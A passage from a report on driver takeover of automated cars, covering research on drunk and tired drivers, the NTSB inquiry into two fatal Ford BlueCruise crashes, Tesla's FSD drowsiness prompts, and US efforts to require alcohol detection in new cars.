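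Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the time the driver needs, level off, and then slowly decline. The improvement is well supported. The evidence for the decline is mostly about comfort and efficiency, though there is also a concern that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. In one of the studies they cite, elderly drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. Nobody has yet fitted the curve to data, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge by setting out the experiments it would take.

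They propose an adaptive time budget. The car would predict how long the driver needs at that moment to take over, add a buffer and time its request accordingly. This could work well for the events that Regulation 157 calls planned. It would help much less with unplanned events, because the road situation then limits the time available and the car can only extend it by slowing down.

### Drunk drivers

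Nearly all the drivers so far were sober and rested. Researchers have studied how alcohol affects takeovers much less than how phones and films do. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024) screened nearly 25,000 records for their review, *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving*, and included 53 experiments, only two of which they classed as involving automation.

One of the two alcohol studies, Berthelon and Gineyt (2014), probably doesn't belong among the 53. It compared "automated" with "controlled" driving in the psychological sense. Automated skills, such as holding a lane, are those a practised driver uses without thinking, while controlled ones, such as responding to a sudden hazard, take deliberate effort. The car did not drive itself. Without this study, the 53 include only one takeover experiment with alcohol.

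*Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* (Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues, 2018) tested 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator at three alcohol levels: a placebo, a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and 0.08%, the legal limit in most US states. The simulated car drove at Level 3 while the drivers were busy with a simple task. According to Dong and colleagues, the drivers faced seven different takeover events modelled on real driving, such as a pedestrian crossing. The takeover request consisted of a spoken "take over", a message and a picture of hands grasping the wheel.

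At a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, drivers took longer to take over than they did on the placebo, and then controlled their speed and lane position less well. At 0.05%, average performance was also worse than on the placebo, but on fewer measures, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The 0.05% result does not show that drivers are unimpaired at that level, because a study of 36 drivers can easily miss a modest impairment. Research on ordinary driving gives reason to expect one. *The influence of alcohol and automation on drivers' visual behavior* (Tivesten, Broo and Ljung Aust, 2023) cites work showing that crash risk is clearly higher at 0.04 to 0.05% and climbs exponentially above 0.1%. Wiedemann and colleagues also tested no level above 0.08%, and many people who drive drunk have had much more than that.

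The drivers were probably not typical drunk drivers either. A registration that appears to describe the same experiment, MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, limits the trial to people who had between one drink a month and 14 a week, and excludes anyone whose questionnaire answers suggested a risk of alcohol abuse. That is a sensible precaution when experimenters supply the alcohol, but it leaves out heavy drinkers. In the studies of manual driving that Dong and colleagues reviewed, frequent drinkers reacted faster after drinking than occasional drinkers did, and binge drinkers felt less sedated and more confident about driving at the same dose. Heavy drinkers might therefore take over somewhat faster but also be more willing to try when they should not.

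A longer time budget can compensate for the delay in taking over at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, but the poorer steering and speed control that follow need a different remedy. These results don't suggest that a driver at 0.08% would fail Regulation 157's check for attentiveness.

Tivesten and colleagues studied where drunk drivers look, using a slightly higher target blood alcohol level of 0.1%. On a test track near Gothenburg, Volvo employees drove a real car at 50 km/h for about half an hour while sober, drank vodka for up to 45 minutes, and then drove again. Of the 26 people in the final sample, ten drove manually, eight used an assistance system that they had to supervise, and eight used the same system without its hands-on-wheel reminder and were told that the car was responsible for driving. A safety driver with a second set of pedals sat beside them during the drunk drives.

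Alcohol lengthened drivers' glances away from the road, most clearly during visually demanding tasks on the centre screen. Drivers took 13 to 30 seconds to dial their own phone number when sober, but the slowest took 114 seconds when drunk. Drivers who believed the car was in charge looked away for much longer, even when sober. Long glances away from the road are therefore normal in a Level 3 car, and a camera system that uses them to detect drinking would have to account for the driving mode and what the driver is doing.

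Tivesten and colleagues did not test takeovers, but their study gives some idea of how quickly an intoxicated driver can deteriorate. The session was to end early if the driver fell asleep, felt unwell or drove too unsteadily in the safety driver's judgment. All 26 people completed four laps and 25 completed seven, but only 12 completed all nine.

### Tired and sleeping drivers

Researchers typically make drivers tired by restricting their sleep the night before, controlling their caffeine, and putting them through a long, boring automated drive. They track sleepiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale or trained observers. This method mixes drowsiness with fatigue, which Liang and colleagues treat as distinct because a person can be fatigued without being sleepy.

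*Asleep at the automated wheel*, the study of long drives mentioned earlier, separates fatigue caused by lack of sleep from fatigue caused by monotony. Its 60 participants were either short of sleep or only had a monotonous drive, and they drove either manually or with automation. Those using automation showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes.

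After the takeover request, drivers who had only had a long drive took an average of 2.4 seconds to switch off the automation (standard deviation 0.9), and sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds (standard deviation 2.1). Much of the gap came from roughly three in ten of the sleep-deprived drivers, who were much slower than the rest, so the average overstates the delay for most of that group. Drivers coming out of automation were also slower than manual drivers to glance at their speed, and more likely to stay behind a braking car than to overtake it. Staying behind may well have been the wiser choice, but it could also mean they had not yet worked out whether the next lane was clear.

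Other experiments disagree about how much tiredness matters. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, cites Feldhütter, Kroll and Bengler's *Wake up and take over!* (2018) for the point that tired drivers may need longer to shift their attention back to driving. But a simulator experiment on prolonged automated driving found that the traffic situation strongly influenced takeover performance, while changes in the driver's state had no influence.

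One explanation for the disagreement is that a loud request is itself stimulating. It may rouse a driver who is only bored, at least for the half minute that the experimenters measure, but do much less for one who slept only four hours. This would fit the gap between the two groups in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, although that study was not designed to test the idea.

There is less evidence on drivers who are asleep. In at most five studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers whose eyes were closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer on average to take over than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Closing one's eyes is not the same as sleeping, so this figure is better treated as a lower bound for a sleeping driver. Wörle and colleagues (2020) let people fall asleep during automated driving in a simulator. The drivers responded more slowly and drove worse after waking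 than when they had stayed awake.

Takeover time is a poor measure of how sleep affects drivers, because their slowness after waking lasts beyond the handover. A woken driver might take the wheel only a few seconds late and still be impaired several exits later, long after the simulator has stopped recording. Designers who want to let people sleep would have to decide when a takeover ends. The usual definition ends it when the driver first touches the brake.

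This literature gives no threshold of tiredness or alcohol at which a car should refuse to hand over control to the driver. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their model because too few studies recorded it, and they list fatigue and alcohol among the hidden influences that might explain why results differ so much between laboratories. Some of the drivers treated as alert in the 129 studies were presumably quite sleepy.

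### Predicting the takeover from sensors

If a car could predict how a particular driver would respond to a takeover request, it would not need a general threshold. The best-known attempt is DeepTake (2021), by Pakdamanian and colleagues, which predicts whether the driver will respond, how long she will take, and how well she will drive afterwards.

The software takes in physiological signals from wearable sensors, data from the car on its own state, the researchers' notes on what the driver is doing instead of driving, and a pre-trip questionnaire about the driver. It cuts these streams into segments, extracts features from each segment and passes them to a neural network, which classifies whether the driver responds and whether takeover time and quality are low, medium or high. The training examples came from a simulated four-lane rural highway where obstacles appeared without warning in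 the driver's lane.

The developers reported that DeepTake predicted response correctly in 96% of cases, takeover time in 93% and quality in 83%. They say earlier models, which predicted only time or only quality, were between 61% and 79% accurate, which they consider too low for practical use.

The gain is real, but "takeover time" here measures only physical readiness, because the clock stops when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel. A driver can do that without having seen the obstacle. Liang and colleagues set physical readiness aside because it varies so little with the situation.

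Takeover quality depends only on how far the car moved sideways. A shift of 3.5 to 7 metres, about one lane, counts as high quality. A shift of 7 to 10 metres counts as medium because it risks a crash with traffic further across, and anything under 3.5 metres counts as low because the driver has not steered round the obstacle. This makes sense if swerving is the only way to avoid a crash. But a driver who brakes smoothly and stops behind the obstacle would also be rated low, though that may be the right response on a real road.

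Overall accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. If 95 of every 100 drivers respond to the request, a program that always predicts a response will be right 95% of the time but miss every driver who needs help. The figure that matters for safety is how often the model classifies drivers as fast or responsive when they are neither, which overall accuracy does not show. The developers used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the model trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, in rotation. If the same person's takeovers appear in both the training and test data, the model may be partly recognizing individuals, and its accuracy would drop for new drivers.

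DeepTake, like Driver-Net, has no input that measures alcohol. Heart rate rises with drinking, so a model might detect signs of drinking, but only if its training data included drunk drivers.

It is also unclear which sensors would work outside a laboratory. Liang and colleagues describe visual attention signals in their text as validated and ready for use, but their comparison of inputs lists driver cameras as "emerging" and sensitive to lighting and obstruction. They consistently describe wearable sensors as prone to noise and best treated as an optional extra. Few owners are likely to wear a heart-rate monitor so that their car can time its interruptions.

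A driver's lasting abilities may be another useful input for judging fitness to drive. *Highly automated driving* (2025) compared people's scores on tests of attention and mental control with whether they crashed during a takeover. Working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, was the main predictor of success, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. However, people who were better at suppressing automatic responses were more likely to crash. Perhaps they hesitated when they needed to react quickly, but this is a guess. Alcohol impairs memory and decision-making, so weaker working memory is one plausible way that drinking could make takeovers less successful.

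### From the simulator to the road

Zhang and colleagues point out that people could respond more slowly in a simulator than on a road because they feel less danger. But other features of the experiments make people faster. Participants know that the study is about automated cars, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Because these biases run in opposite directions, it isn't safe to assume that real drivers will be either quicker or slower than simulator drivers.

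The effect of practice is harder to interpret. Drivers may respond to the first takeover request in an experiment as an owner would in her first week with the car, and to the fifth as she would in her third month. After a year of requests that all turned out to be harmless, she might respond even faster, or she might respond more slowly because she no longer expects danger. An afternoon in a simulator cannot show which she would do.

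Zhang and colleagues think that simulators are more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size. If so, it is reasonable to believe that holding a phone also slows takeovers on real roads, but not to base a legal time budget on the delay measured in a simulator. The finding that a blood alcohol level of 0.08% makes takeovers slower and worse should also carry over, particularly since it agrees with decades of research on ordinary driving, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

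Takeovers by drunk or sleeping drivers are hard to test on real roads. An experimenter cannot ethically expose a drunk person to an emergency on a public road, and even on a closed track, Tivesten and colleagues limited the speed and gave a sober colleague a brake pedal.

Many of the studies had only about 20 participants, too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, however good the simulator. If all 20 take over safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 36 drivers, as in the alcohol experiment, the upper limit is 8%. Showing that fewer than one driver in a thousand fails would take about 3,000 drivers with no failures, and even that failure rate would be a poor standard for a car that asks the driver to take over on every commute.

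Pooling the studies doesn't solve this, because a driver who never reacts has no takeover time and is left out of the mean, which makes the group look better than it was. Zhang and colleagues note that this happened in some of the experiments. They conclude that their analysis cannot be used to estimate crash risk or recommend a safe time budget, since accidents come from extreme cases such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

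## Ford's BlueCruise crashes and Tesla's drowsiness prompts

In early 2024, two American drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, ran into stopped cars at motorway speed. Both were driving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and neither car issued a takeover request. The NTSB published its investigation in March 2026, and the data it recovered from the cars show in detail how the driver monitoring system responded to one distracted driver and one drunk one.

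BlueCruise holds the car in its lane and keeps a set speed and following distance. On motorways that Ford has mapped for it, the driver may take her hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, but she must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks her head and eyes. If she looks away for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual warning, usually with a chime. If she keeps looking away, the warnings grow more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to a crawl or a stop.

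### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston at about 9:45 p.m., in the centre lane of Interstate 10. He was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), slightly over the 70 mph limit, and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and he had a clear view of the Honda for the last 400 metres, or about 12 seconds. A woman further ahead had noticed it in time to change lanes. The man hit the Honda without braking or steering, and its driver died.

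The dead man's blood alcohol concentration was 0.326, about four times the legal limit in Texas. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, but thought alcohol might explain it. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." They found no signs of intoxication in him.

The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The distances in the table assume a steady 74.7 mph.

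| Time before impact | Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start of the glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. The glance that began 120 metres out was probably his last real chance. If he had taken two seconds to respond and then braked as hard as a dry road allows, he would have needed about 124 metres to stop, so he would have hit the Honda slowly, if at all. He could also have changed lanes. But the glance lasted 0.4 seconds, which was apparently too short for him to work out that the car ahead was stationary, on an empty road where he had no reason to expect it.

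### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving north on Interstate 95 through a long stretch of roadworks. Her car was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died, and again neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered.

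She told police that she had been drinking but refused a police blood test at the hospital. The hospital's own test, about three and a half hours after the crash, found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood. Serum holds more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 per hour. This gives a blood alcohol concentration of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08 and well above the highest level in the takeover experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues.

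The estimate assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol before the crash, which is less certain if she had also used cannabis. A later sample, which police obtained by warrant, had an alcohol level of 0.078 and 7 nanograms per millilitre of THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. The NTSB gave this sample little weight because nobody had documented when it was taken, and because a frequent user can have that much THC in the blood long after the effects have worn off.

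The monitoring system recorded that she was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact, and it classified her as attentive with high confidence. The one photograph it saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her sitting upright with both eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand at about the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show the use of other apps, and investigators never obtained the phone.

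The NTSB found that she had adequate opportunity to avoid the crash, though this is less clear than in San Antonio. The curve of the road allowed at least 160 metres of clear view, which is five seconds at her speed of 72 mph and nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars for part of that time. Its driver, whom police did not report as distracted or impaired, swerved round them but lost control and hit the barriers. A sober driver might also have crashed at 72 mph, but probably not at 45.

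### How the monitor passed both drivers

Ford's five-second timer reset whenever the system detected the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio, the driver's longest look at the screen in the final five seconds was 1.6 seconds, too short to trigger a warning. Each look was also within NHTSA's recommended two-second maximum for in-car devices. The danger came from repeated looks, which the system did not add up. Allowing for two earlier warnings, the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

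In the Philadelphia crash, the timer probably never started, because the driver's phone was in line with the road. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is out of its view. The software can estimate the direction of her gaze but not what she is looking at.

NTSB investigators tested this in November 2024 on a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan. They matched a volunteer's position to the crash photograph and had him look at a phone he held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", the only zone that counts as attentive, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, or at markers just below the windscreen, it nearly always classified his gaze correctly as off the road. The volunteer was taller than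 the Philadelphia driver and the car was parked, so the test shows only that she could have used her phone without a warning.

Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness, drunkenness or other impairment. The car's separate drowsiness feature analysed how the driver steers, so it had nothing to analyse while BlueCruise was steering. If the Philadelphia driver had put the phone away and looked ahead, even a perfect gaze tracker would have classified her as attentive. She closely resembles the driver described earlier who looks ready to take over but is not fit to drive.

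Existing technology could have prevented some of this. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
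| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under the Euro NCAP rule, the San Antonio driver would very likely have received a further warning, unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds at some point. It is less clear whether he would have heeded it. He received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before hers. Such a warning stops when the driver looks up, which is all the system can verify. In the takeover experiments, too, drivers could physically respond well before they understood the road.

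### Why neither car braked

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for objects the sensors have never registered as moving. Road signs and bridge supports can produce the same radar signal as a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that its vehicles would brake unnecessarily in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not tell drivers about this limit.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when the combined radar and camera data give a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but nobody knows whether it sounded. The equivalent module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to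 react to a stopped car at night and at high speed.

Neither car detected in time that it had reached its limit, so neither driver had a time budget for taking over. At Level 2, warnings about where the driver is looking therefore matter more than the wording or tone of a takeover request.

Better emergency braking would help even when the driver is drunk, because it doesn't depend on her. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph, and to start braking for one at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if the car in the San Antonio crash had begun emergency braking 146 feet (45 metres) from the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74, cutting the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The standard does not specify how much a car must slow down from 74 mph,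 so this illustrates the possible benefit rather than predicting it.

### Did the drivers rely too much on the car?

The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance, which means using automation without properly monitoring it or in conditions it was not designed for. In San Antonio, it found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and that overreliance led to the distraction. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment from alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The NTSB attributed this distraction to overreliance too. The driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting feature also contributed.

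The evidence for overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver had owned the car from new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seems to have understood how BlueCruise worked. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand, and there is no recording of how he behaved when he drove that way. In Philadelphia, the NTSB could not establish whether the driver had used BlueCruise before. It inferred overreliance from an earlier warning she received and from where she probably held her phone, a position that kept her from getting another warning. A drunk driver might well have used her phone in an ordinary car too.

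Wider research makes the inference more plausible. Several studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers do more unrelated things, and look away for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. Drivers do this more with newer systems that steer for longer without help than with older ones from the same manufacturer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating their system as self-driving, depending on the make, so the design or the marketing probably affects what owners think their system can do.

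The IIHS also compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only collision warnings and emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems, but it does not support the idea that Level 2 makes up for an inattentive driver.

One way to reduce overreliance is to keep the driver involved in steering instead of warning her when her attention drifts. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car let them share the steering, though lane-keeping was less precise. This approach works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, but BlueCruise's selling point is hands-free driving.

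### What the NTSB asked for, and what happened

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked Ford to make the driver monitors in its new cars count repeated short glances away from the road, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers could turn it off, and to allow less speeding. Ford's optional speed-limiting feature let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, and BlueCruise did not require it. The Philadelphia driver cannot have been using the feature, because she was going 27 mph over the limit.

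The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with recorders that show what the automation was doing before a crash. None of the newly recommended measures would detect a drunk driver who keeps her eyes on the road, so the NTSB repeated its 2022 call for alcohol detection in every new car. NHTSA had already missed a deadline set by Congress on alcohol detection.

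CBT News reported that Ford noted one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's point is fair about the Philadelphia crash but doesn't explain the one in San Antonio, where the driver was apparently sober and the monitor classified him as attentive.

NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a step that precedes any decision on a recall. The investigation covers 129,222 cars, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. NHTSA said the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at high speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes. By June 2025, when it sent Ford *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), NHTSA knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. As of late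 2026, it appears to have announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider rules on recording data from Level 2 systems.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver wrote on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The lack of data affects more than these two cases. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically. These counts therefore don't measure which system is safer.

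### Tesla's offer to drowsy drivers

Ford's monitor is meant to bring a driver's eyes back to the road. In 2025 Tesla began suggesting that drivers struggling to stay awake let the car do more of the driving.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver must supervise it. On 11 September 2025 a hacker known as @greentheonly, who studies Tesla's software, described new messages in version 2025.32.3. According to the trade site EVMagz, they appear when someone is driving by hand and the car detects signs of inattention. A driver who drifts out of her lane sees "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused", and a sleepy one sees "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla already had a drowsiness warning based on yawns and blinking, which Morris (2023) described in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks*.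 The new messages differ in advising the driver to use FSD.

Tesla has since relaxed its supervision of FSD drivers in at least one respect. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on X that the latest version would allow texting at the wheel, depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla monitors FSD users with a cabin camera and gives them "strikes" for inattention, but these checks have not always worked. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* describes a driver who napped in the front seat during a road trip.

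The prompts are more defensible than they first sound. A driver who sees one is already on the road and driving badly. Drowsy drivers typically drift out of their lane, and staying in the lane is what these systems do best. Someone who nods off for three seconds at 70 mph travels about 94 metres. If she is steering by hand, she may end up in a ditch, but with FSD on she will probably still be in her lane. Advising her to pull over is safer only if she does it, and many tired drivers keep going.

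Some owners also say that supervising keeps them alert. One poster on the Cybertruck Owners Club forum wrote that FSD lets him shift position more often and that he is most aware of his surroundings when it is driving. CleanTechnica's *Why Do Tesla Fans Say They Don't Experience Drowsiness & Distraction* (2021) compares supervision to a stimulating video game, because the driver keeps looking out for what the software does well and badly. These are enthusiasts describing themselves, and looking for mistakes gets duller as the software improves. Another forum member doubted that turning on FSD would help a drowsy person focus and expected it to do the opposite.

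The experiments support the sceptic, since drivers in *Asleep at the automated wheel* tired sooner with automation than when driving by hand. A person who turns on FSD because she is sleepy is likely to get sleepier. "Stay focused with FSD" therefore gets the effect on attention backwards, even if the car holds its lane perfectly.

She would also be supervising a system that most needs supervision when something unusual happens. The NTSB warned in its BlueCruise report that driver assistance should not be used to make up for fatigue or impairment. The Ford crashes are limited evidence about Tesla, since FSD in 2025 was more capable than BlueCruise in 2022 and might well have stopped for the Honda. But as long as FSD needs supervision, nobody will be there to catch its errors if the driver is asleep.

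Whether the prompt makes drivers safer depends on how much further they drive because of it. Suppose that FSD halved a sleepy driver's risk of crashing per mile. If the prompt reassured her enough to drive twice as far before stopping, it would not reduce her overall risk, and if it led her to skip a rest stop, it could easily increase that risk. No published study seems to have measured either the reduction in risk per mile or the extra distance. Tesla could probably estimate both, because its cars record when the prompt appears, whether the driver accepts it and how long she keeps driving.

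A different message might keep most of the benefit. The car could offer to hold the lane as far as the next exit or rest area, and tell the driver plainly that she needs to stop there and sleep. She would still be an unreliable supervisor, but for a few minutes instead of the rest of the night.

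## The American mandate to detect impaired drivers, and Europe's drowsiness warnings

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, gave the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, three years to issue a safety standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in every new passenger car. NHTSA missed that deadline.

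The law allows two kinds of technology, or a combination of them. One monitors how the driver performs, identifies whether she may be impaired, and prevents or limits driving if she is. The other detects whether her blood alcohol concentration is at or above 0.08 and, if so, also prevents or limits driving. Monitoring performance could in principle catch a driver affected by drugs. Measuring alcohol would catch someone like the Philadelphia driver even if she drove steadily until the crash.

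Both kinds must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car. That rules out the ignition interlock, a device that convicted drunk drivers often have to blow into before the engine will start. The definition doesn't specify what it means to "limit" driving, which could mean anything from capping the car at a low speed to preventing it from moving.

### Why there is no rule

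The deadline passed in November 2024. The law allows up to three more years if the Secretary of Transportation finds that no standard can yet satisfy the general statute on vehicle safety, and it requires NHTSA to explain the delay to Congress every year. NHTSA's latest explanation, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), came out in February 2026, fourteen months after the previous one, and gives no date for a proposal. Carmakers get two to three years to comply after a final rule, so a rule issued on the last permitted date would reach new cars between late 2029 and late 2030.

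NHTSA says it still intends to issue the rule, but it sees three obstacles. It knows of no product that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, it has no settled test for such a product, and it has not decided what a car should do once it detects a drunk driver.

The December 2024 edition of NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* describes a review of 331 technologies, which found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment during driving. The 2026 edition repeats that conclusion.

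The second problem is as much legal as technical. A US safety standard has to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass, so NHTSA can't base its test on drunk volunteers. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drinker's breath and is exploring one for touch sensors, which measure alcohol through the skin. Cameras that look for the effects of alcohol would need different tests. NHTSA also wants to study how the car itself affects a sensor's readings, but no production car has a breath or touch sensor, and carmakers have little reason to install one before they know what the rule will require.

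### Measuring alcohol directly

NHTSA and carmakers have worked on alcohol sensors since 2008 in a partnership called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). Its main product is a breath sensor with no mouthpiece. Measuring alcohol this way is difficult because the breath mixes with cabin air before it reaches the sensor, which dilutes the alcohol by an unknown amount.

The sensor corrects for this by also measuring carbon dioxide. Air leaving the lungs is about 5% carbon dioxide, compared with roughly 0.04% in ordinary air. Mixing dilutes the alcohol and the carbon dioxide by the same factor. If the sensor finds 0.5% carbon dioxide, the breath has been diluted about tenfold, so the software multiplies the alcohol reading by ten. The sensor measures both gases by how much infrared light they absorb.

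Pirooz, Allen and colleagues tested four generations of the sensor on 70 volunteers over 187 days in *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (2026). The volunteers drank measured doses of alcohol, mostly vodka, then breathed towards the sensors while a catheter drew their blood. Across more than 9,000 paired readings, the sensor and blood results correlated at 0.89.

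That is a strong result for a sensor without a mouthpiece, but it is limited evidence that the device can tell whether a driver is above or below 0.08. Blood alcohol in the study ranged from zero to 0.22, and over a range that wide even a fairly imprecise instrument correlates well. About a fifth of the variation in blood alcohol remained unexplained, and Pirooz and colleagues do not report how often the device would be wrong at the legal limit. Raw readings near the limit also ran a little high. On the published regression line, a reading of 0.080 corresponds to a blood level of about 0.074.

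The test conditions were also easier than those in a car. The volunteers sat in a recliner and breathed towards the sensor on instruction, with no drunk passenger beside them. For 15 to 20 minutes after a drink, alcohol left in the mouth inflated the readings, so a driver who finished a glass of wine and walked straight to her car might be flagged because of the last mouthful. The DADSS programme funded the study, which covers generations 3.0 to 3.3 of the sensor. The version for sale will be generation 4.

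Nearly 30% of participants said they felt safe to drive at an alcohol level of 0.08, which matters for any car that relies on asking its driver. The figure may be unreliable because the published mood ratings come from only 17 people, but it agrees with the wider research that Pirooz and colleagues cite on how badly drinkers judge their own impairment.

DADSS expects to finish the fully passive version by the end of 2026 and to start licensing it in early 2027. In December 2024, NHTSA expected licensing by the end of 2025, followed by 18 to 24 months of work to fit the sensor into cars. If that work takes as long as NHTSA estimated, the first cars with the sensor would come in late 2028 or early 2029. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the charity that campaigned for the law, gives an earlier date. According to its *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, carmakers received the breath-sensor design in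 2025, ready to build into new vehicles. DADSS currently offers only prototype kits for internal testing, so MADD may mean an earlier design.

The programme's second sensor shines a laser into the driver's skin where the driver touches part of the car, and measures the alcohol in the tissue from the reflected light. It has worked in the laboratory, but it still needs to become smaller, cheaper and more durable. DADSS stopped developing it in April 2025 because funding was late.

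### Inferring alcohol from the eyes

Many new cars already have a camera pointed at the driver. It can't measure alcohol, but new software might be enough to let it detect drunk drivers. MADD estimates that this could cost less than $10 per car, compared with $150 to $200 at first for the breath sensor. The driver monitoring suppliers Seeing Machines and Smart Eye have both announced alcohol detection, and Smart Eye's is due in two Japanese car models in 2028.

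The best public test of the idea comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026), 36 adults drove a simulator sober and at four breath alcohol levels from 0.055 to 0.100. A camera recorded measures such as eye opening, pupil size and gaze, and police officers rated the same people from videos.

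The researchers scored both methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen drive above the threshold as more suspicious than a randomly chosen drive below it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At a threshold of 0.05, the camera and the officers both scored 0.75. At 0.08, the camera scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64.

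The lower score at 0.08 makes sense given the design. At the 0.05 threshold, the task was to separate sober people from people who had been drinking. At 0.08, it was to separate people at 0.085 and 0.100 from a group that included people at 0.055 and 0.070, whose eyes probably looked much the same. The visible effects of alcohol change gradually, so a camera has no distinct change to detect at the legal limit.

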